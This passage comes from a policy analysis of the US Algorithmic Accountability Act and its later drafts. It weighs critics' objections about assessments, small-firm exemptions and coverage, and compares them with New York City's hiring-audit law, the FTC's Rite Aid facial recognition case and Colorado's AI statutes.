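The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* says it is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, along with foundations and companies in many other industries. The list is current, not from 2019, but Dastin reported at the time that ITIF had industry representatives on its board. The bill's sponsors used Amazon and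 Facebook, now Meta, as their two examples. These ties are a reason to check New's arguments carefully, but two of his proposals, publishing assessments and covering smaller firms, would have made the law more demanding for business.

### Updates, small firms and harmless systems

Developers often update software many times after releasing it. New argued that companies could not reassess their software after every minor update, and that the bill gave no guidance on how to fit assessments into this process.

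Under the bill, the FTC would have set the timetable for assessing existing systems, while new systems would have needed an assessment before use. But the bill didn't explain when an updated system became a new one. The size of the change to the code would be a poor test, because retraining a hiring program on last year's decisions could change its scores a great deal without changing any code. The FTC could have required a quick check of the results after each update and a full assessment only after a significant change.

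Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, argued in written answers to the U.S. Senate that there are fundamental limits on how well anyone can foresee what a program will do, unless it is very simple. New likewise thought that even the most extensive internal reviews would miss some problems. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a system after its release, which the bill allowed for, but a weaker argument against testing it beforehand. A company can discover that a hiring program marks down graduates of women's colleges without predicting everything the program might do.

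New also objected to the exemption for smaller firms, because a harmful decision is just as harmful when a small company makes it. Richardson's point about start-ups that screen résumés supports him. The sponsors presented the exemption as flexibility for small businesses, and the best argument for it is cost. If an assessment cost $200,000, that would be 0.4% of annual receipts for a company that takes in $50 million, but 10% for one that takes in $2 million. A simpler assessment for small firms might have addressed both concerns.

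New's last objection was that the bill defined high risk too broadly. He gave the example of a clothing retailer that uses data on its customers' gender to decide how much floor space to give to different items. That decision doesn't call for a study of discrimination. New was right that the wording was too broad, though if the analysis didn't count as an automated decision system, the retailer might have had to do only the narrower data protection impact assessment, which is easier to justify for a database on millions of people.

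MacCarthy also argued that the bill's breadth could have serious consequences. Because it covered moderation software, it would have given the FTC some influence over how social media platforms handle speech. He thought the agency might even require a platform to show that its measures against disinformation affected Democratic and Republican campaigns equally. He considered this unlikely under the bill as written, because such a requirement was so far from the FTC's main work, but warned that Congress could add a political neutrality requirement during negotiations.

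MacCarthy still saw value in assessing this software. A platform that wrongly labels someone a terrorist may share their name with other platforms or give their details to the police. He recommended that platforms test their systems voluntarily, weigh the harm of removing innocent posts against the harm of missing dangerous ones, and give people an effective way to complain.

### The voluntary alternative

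New would have preferred Congress to study the subject for longer. If Congress insisted on legislating, he wanted the FTC to publish guidance and companies to decide for themselves whether to carry out assessments. If the FTC later found that an automated system had harmed consumers, a company whose assessment met the guidelines would be presumed to have had no ill intent and could get a set period, such as 30 or 60 days, to fix the system. The FTC could act against companies that had not done a proper assessment or did not fix the problem in time.

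This plan deals with a weakness in the bill. A company that studies its software may create evidence against itself, because a report showing bias also shows that the company knew. Some protection would make companies more willing to look for problems and record them honestly.

But the incentive works only if companies expect the FTC to catch them. Suppose an assessment costs $200,000 and would save a company from a $4 million penalty. It pays for itself only if the chance of that penalty is above

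$200,000 ÷ $4,000,000 = 5%.

If the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is just $40,000, and a company that cares only about money will skip the assessment. The chance is likely to be low for hiring and advertising, because the people affected rarely know what they have missed. Under the bill, failing to carry out a required assessment would have been a violation even if the FTC had not found harm, and the agency could have checked by asking for the document.

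The repair period also does not help people the system has already harmed. If a program wrongly rejects a tenant in March and the company fixes it in October, the tenant has still lost the flat. New's proposal would therefore work better as an addition to compulsory assessments than as a replacement for them. Congress could have required companies to test their systems, given those that tested properly a short time to correct what they had missed, and still let consumers recover their losses.

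### The bill's path in Congress

Congress recorded no action on either version of the bill after 11 April 2019, the day after the sponsors introduced them. Booker was the only cosponsor in the Senate, while Clarke's House version had 26 cosponsors by October 2019 and eventually 31.

The record lists no hearing on the bill. The closest was on 25 June 2019, when Richardson testified before a subcommittee of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) shows that the hearing was about persuasive technology on internet platforms, and Richardson's written testimony cited the bill only in a footnote. Whittaker testified the next day, but to a House committee that was not responsible for the bill.

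A month before the sponsors introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, senators from both parties had proposed a bill that would require outside testing of facial recognition for bias, O'Brien reported. But no Republican supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was much broader. MacCarthy thought that without a Republican supporter, it was unlikely to get a hearing in the Senate, where Republicans ran the committees. Clarke was vice chair of the House committee that received her bill, but she couldn't schedule a hearing herself.

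MacCarthy thought the bill's best chance was to become part of a national privacy law, which both chambers were considering. Other privacy proposals already contained similar ideas. A draft by the chipmaker Intel would have required companies to study whether their automated decisions were reasonably free of bias and error, and one by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, would have required the FTC to prohibit unfair targeted advertising. MacCarthy thought the prospects were better in the House, where the bill's cosponsors included Karen Bass, who chaired the Congressional Black Caucus. He believed the caucus had enough influence there to block a privacy law that ignored algorithmic bias. That Congress ended in January 2021 without passing a national privacy law.

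## What later drafts and similar laws show about the disputed points

The sponsors introduced new versions of the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Most of the changes came in 2022, when the text grew from 15 pages to around 50, as Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) noted in *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The sponsors had consulted dozens of experts, advocacy groups and others on how to improve the bill, according to the Office of Senator Baldwin's *Senator Baldwin Co-Sponsors Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The redrafts show what the sponsors came to prefer after that advice, but they don't prove that the critics of 2019 were right, because Congress has not passed any version and so none has been tested in practice.

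Wyden introduced the latest Senate version, S. 2164, on 25 June 2025, and Clarke introduced a House version, H.R. 5511, on 19 September. EPIC (2025) endorsed the new bill. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* listed eight sponsors for the Senate version, all Democrats, and no action since its referral to committee. At the end of August, LegiScan listed the House version as still in committee, with 31 sponsors, also all Democrats. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

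### Whether assessments should stay private

The 2019 bill let each company decide whether to publish its assessments and did not require it to file them. The 2022 draft would still have let a company withhold the full assessment, but would have required it to send the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system and every year afterward. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) keeps this compromise. The summary would cover the system's purpose, its test results, any differences in performance between groups, the likely harms to consumers and the company's efforts to reduce them. The company would also have to list any required steps it found infeasible and explain why.

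The public would see much less. The FTC would publish an annual report on general trends and run a searchable repository of systems. For each system, the repository would list the company and the kind of decision, and link to any page where consumers could contest the result. Where possible, it would also list the data sources and the types of measure the company used to judge performance.

The repository would not have to include the test results. A woman turned down for a job could learn that the employer used a scoring program and how it measured success, but not whether the program gave women lower scores. This falls well short of the publication that New proposed. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* describes the reports under the House version as public.

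The repository could also take about four and a half years after enactment to open. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later, and then another 180 days to open the repository.

New York City already requires companies to publish some results. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses.

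In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The others did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools produced similar results across groups, or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

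The New York State Comptroller's office found similar problems when it audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years.

The New York results are better evidence against letting companies decide privately whether a law applies to them than against making them publish audits. The 2025 Senate bill would give companies less room to exempt themselves, because it covers any computation whose result "serves as a basis" for a decision. But a company that wrongly considered itself exempt would file nothing, and the FTC would still have to find it. To learn whether employers are hiding bad results, a regulator could test the tools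 of a random sample of employers, including those that had posted nothing, and compare the results with the published audits.

### Which companies should be covered

The later drafts keep the $50 million threshold for average annual receipts and add an alternative test of more than $250 million in equity value, the worth of the owners' stake in a company. This would cover start-ups that have little income but that investors value highly. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) also covers smaller vendors, with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, if they supply a system that they expect a large covered company to use in critical decisions. Legisletter's *S. 2164* gives the same thresholds for the 2025 Senate version.

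Other changes narrow the bill. The separate test for data brokers is gone. Holding data on more than 1 million people counts only if the company uses the data to develop or deploy automated decision systems. But a company that met the tests at any time in the previous three years remains covered, so falling below the thresholds for one year doesn't end its duties.

These invented businesses show the difference. All four are within the FTC's jurisdiction.

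| Business | 2019 bill | 2025 Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor selling hiring software to large employers, with $8 million in receipts and data on 200,000 applicants | No | Yes, under the vendor threshold |
| Online lender with $2 million in receipts, 50,000 customers and an equity value of $400 million | No | Yes, because of its equity value |
| Data broker selling tenant reports, with $3 million in receipts, 40,000 files and an equity value of $10 million | Yes | No |
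| Employer with $20 million in receipts and an equity value of $30 million that buys software to score its own applicants | No | No |

The vendor threshold partly addresses New's objection to exempting small firms, because one vendor's mistake can affect applicants at hundreds of employers. Applicants to a small firm would benefit indirectly if the firm bought the same software as a large one. But the small firm would not have to check how it used the software, and a small vendor that sold only to small firms could be exempt. The draft lets companies that aren't covered send the FTC reports voluntarily, though they would have little reason to.

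Mökander and colleagues worried that large companies could avoid oversight by contracting out automated decisions to smaller ones. The vendor threshold makes this harder, and a large company that used a small vendor's scores in its own hiring would still have to assess the process. The outcome is less clear if a very small contractor made the whole decision. Mökander and colleagues preferred the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which placed the same requirements on systems regardless of company size and offered smaller firms help with the cost.

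Whether that would work in the United States depends largely on what an assessment costs a small firm, and there is little evidence on this. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of its new rules' cost to businesses. A trial in which small firms did assessments and recorded their costs and the problems they found would be more useful than further debate about the threshold.

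### Which systems should count

The drafts since 2022 replace the 2019 bill's five criteria for high-risk systems with a test based on what a system helps to decide. Under these drafts, a company must assess any process that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. The Office of Senator Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022) calls this an "augmented critical decision process".

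A critical decision is one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life, relating to the availability, cost or terms of:

- education and vocational training;
- employment;
- essential utilities, including internet access and transport;
- family planning;
- financial services;
- healthcare;
- housing or lodging;
- legal services.

The FTC could add other services and opportunities if decisions about them had comparable effects. The House version also covers critical decisions but calls the systems "covered algorithms", according to PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*.

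The list excludes New's example of the clothing retailer, since floor space for shirts is not a critical decision. It probably also excludes most of the social media moderation that concerned MacCarthy, although someone who earns a living on a platform might argue that a ban affects their self-employment. A shop that uses facial recognition cameras would no longer qualify merely because it handled biometric data or monitored a large public place.

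It is still unclear whether the bill covers the delivery of housing advertisements. People who never see an advertisement may lose a chance to apply for a home, although the advertisement does not determine who gets it. Under the draft, the FTC would define "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" a service, so coverage would depend on the agency's definition.

Mökander and colleagues thought the bill's focus on decisions was better than the European approach of regulating high-risk AI systems, because it avoids arguments about what counts as AI and because the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The bill still leaves out government agencies, including local ones that use software to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse.

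They also praised the requirement to compare a new system with the process it would replace. This partly answers New's complaint that the 2019 bill required companies to assess programs but not people. The 2025 text requires the company to describe any known harms and failures of the old process. However, a company that had never checked its managers for bias might have little to report, and a company that kept using managers alone would still have no duty to assess them.

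#### Problems with measuring performance

The later drafts require companies to test for differences in performance by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics, including combinations of them, which is much more specific than the 2019 bill's requirement to look for bias. But Mökander and colleagues pointed out that "performance" is still vague, and that a company could choose a measure that hides bias. Suppose a lender approves half of its white applicants and half of its Black applicants, but lends white borrowers $20,000 on average and equally qualified Black borrowers $10,000. A test that counts only approvals would miss the discrimination.

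Different measures of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in another. A program that predicted this perfectly would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67,

which fails the four-fifths rule. If the lender approved 50 people from each group instead, it would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and approve ten who would not.

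The 2025 text allows for such conflicts. A company must try to eliminate or reduce likely material harms, but it can leave one in place if it documents a compelling, non-discriminatory reason and explains why no alternative would work. The examples include cases where helping one group would hurt another equally, or where the correction itself would violate civil rights law. This is clearer than the 2019 bill's duty to "reasonably address" problems, though it does not specify which corrections are illegal.

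Mökander and colleagues found two other loopholes. The first is that companies have to compare groups only where they have the information, so they could avoid comparing racial groups by no longer collecting data on race. The 2025 text mentions estimating race from proxies such as ZIP codes, as Meta does, but doesn't clearly require it. The second is that many duties apply only "to the extent possible". The company must record what it could not do, which gives the FTC something to check, but the FTC might have to dispute each excuse separately.

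Researchers could test the narrower list by applying it and the 2019 criteria to the same sample of real systems. The list would look sensible if the systems covered only by the 2019 criteria were mostly harmless shopping software, but it would need to be longer if many of them had seriously harmed people.

### Whether existing law is enough

In December 2023 the FTC used existing law to act against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over the kind of shop camera system that the later drafts probably leave out. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software alerted employees when it matched a customer with someone on the company's list.

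According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 stores for one person on the list. False matches were more likely in stores in communities where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

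The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked whether the vendor had. It also alleged that the company had used poor-quality photographs, trained its employees inadequately and failed to track how often alerts were wrong. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later used another biometric monitoring system, it would have to test that system for inaccuracy and bias. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

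The case supports MacCarthy's view that existing law already covers harmful algorithms. The FTC didn't need a new statute to call the conduct unfair, and its order was severe in some ways. But the order came eleven years after Rite Aid began using the system, imposed no fine, and did not compensate the people whom employees had wrongly accused. An assessment would have made the company ask about accuracy much earlier, and under the 2019 bill, failing to carry out a required one could have led to civil penalties.

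The 2025 version might not have helped, because following a customer around a shop is not a critical decision. However, a customer whom a pharmacy turned away could argue that she had lost access to healthcare. This single case also cannot show how many similar systems the FTC never found.

#### Colorado's AI law

Colorado tried to require testing in advance. Its 2024 law would have made companies manage the risks of AI systems used in important decisions, assess the systems' impact and take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but called for changes because it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the attorney general agreed not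 to enforce it for the time being.

Legislators replaced the law before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the new version passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

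The new law drops the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology that materially influences a decision about jobs, housing, credit or certain other services. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to have a human review the decision, but the company has to provide the review only where commercially reasonable. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about the training data and known limitations.

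These rights would help an applicant rejected because of a wrong address or someone else's criminal record, and the 2019 bill offered nothing comparable. They are much less useful against disparate impact. An explanation of her own rejection can't show a woman that a program rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. To find that out, someone has to compare many applicants, and the new law no longer requires the company to do that. Like New's proposal, the law gives companies time to correct violations. The attorney general must usually allow them 60 days, until this requirement expires in 2030.

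Colorado's decision is evidence that assessment duties are politically vulnerable even where they have passed, but it doesn't show that they failed, because the first law never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to wider pressure against regulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's agreement in May 2026 to delay its AI Act.

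The dispute has continued under the narrower law. The state was still writing the detailed rules in October 2026, when the attorney general said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw argued that this statement would not bind the state and asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules became final. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

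The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day California's rules on automated decisions take effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's privacy regulations require covered businesses to carry out risk assessments, so a form of the duty that Colorado dropped still applies there. If researchers could test similar hiring or lending systems in both states, they could see whether companies that must assess their systems find and correct more group differences than companies that mainly have to answer individual complaints.
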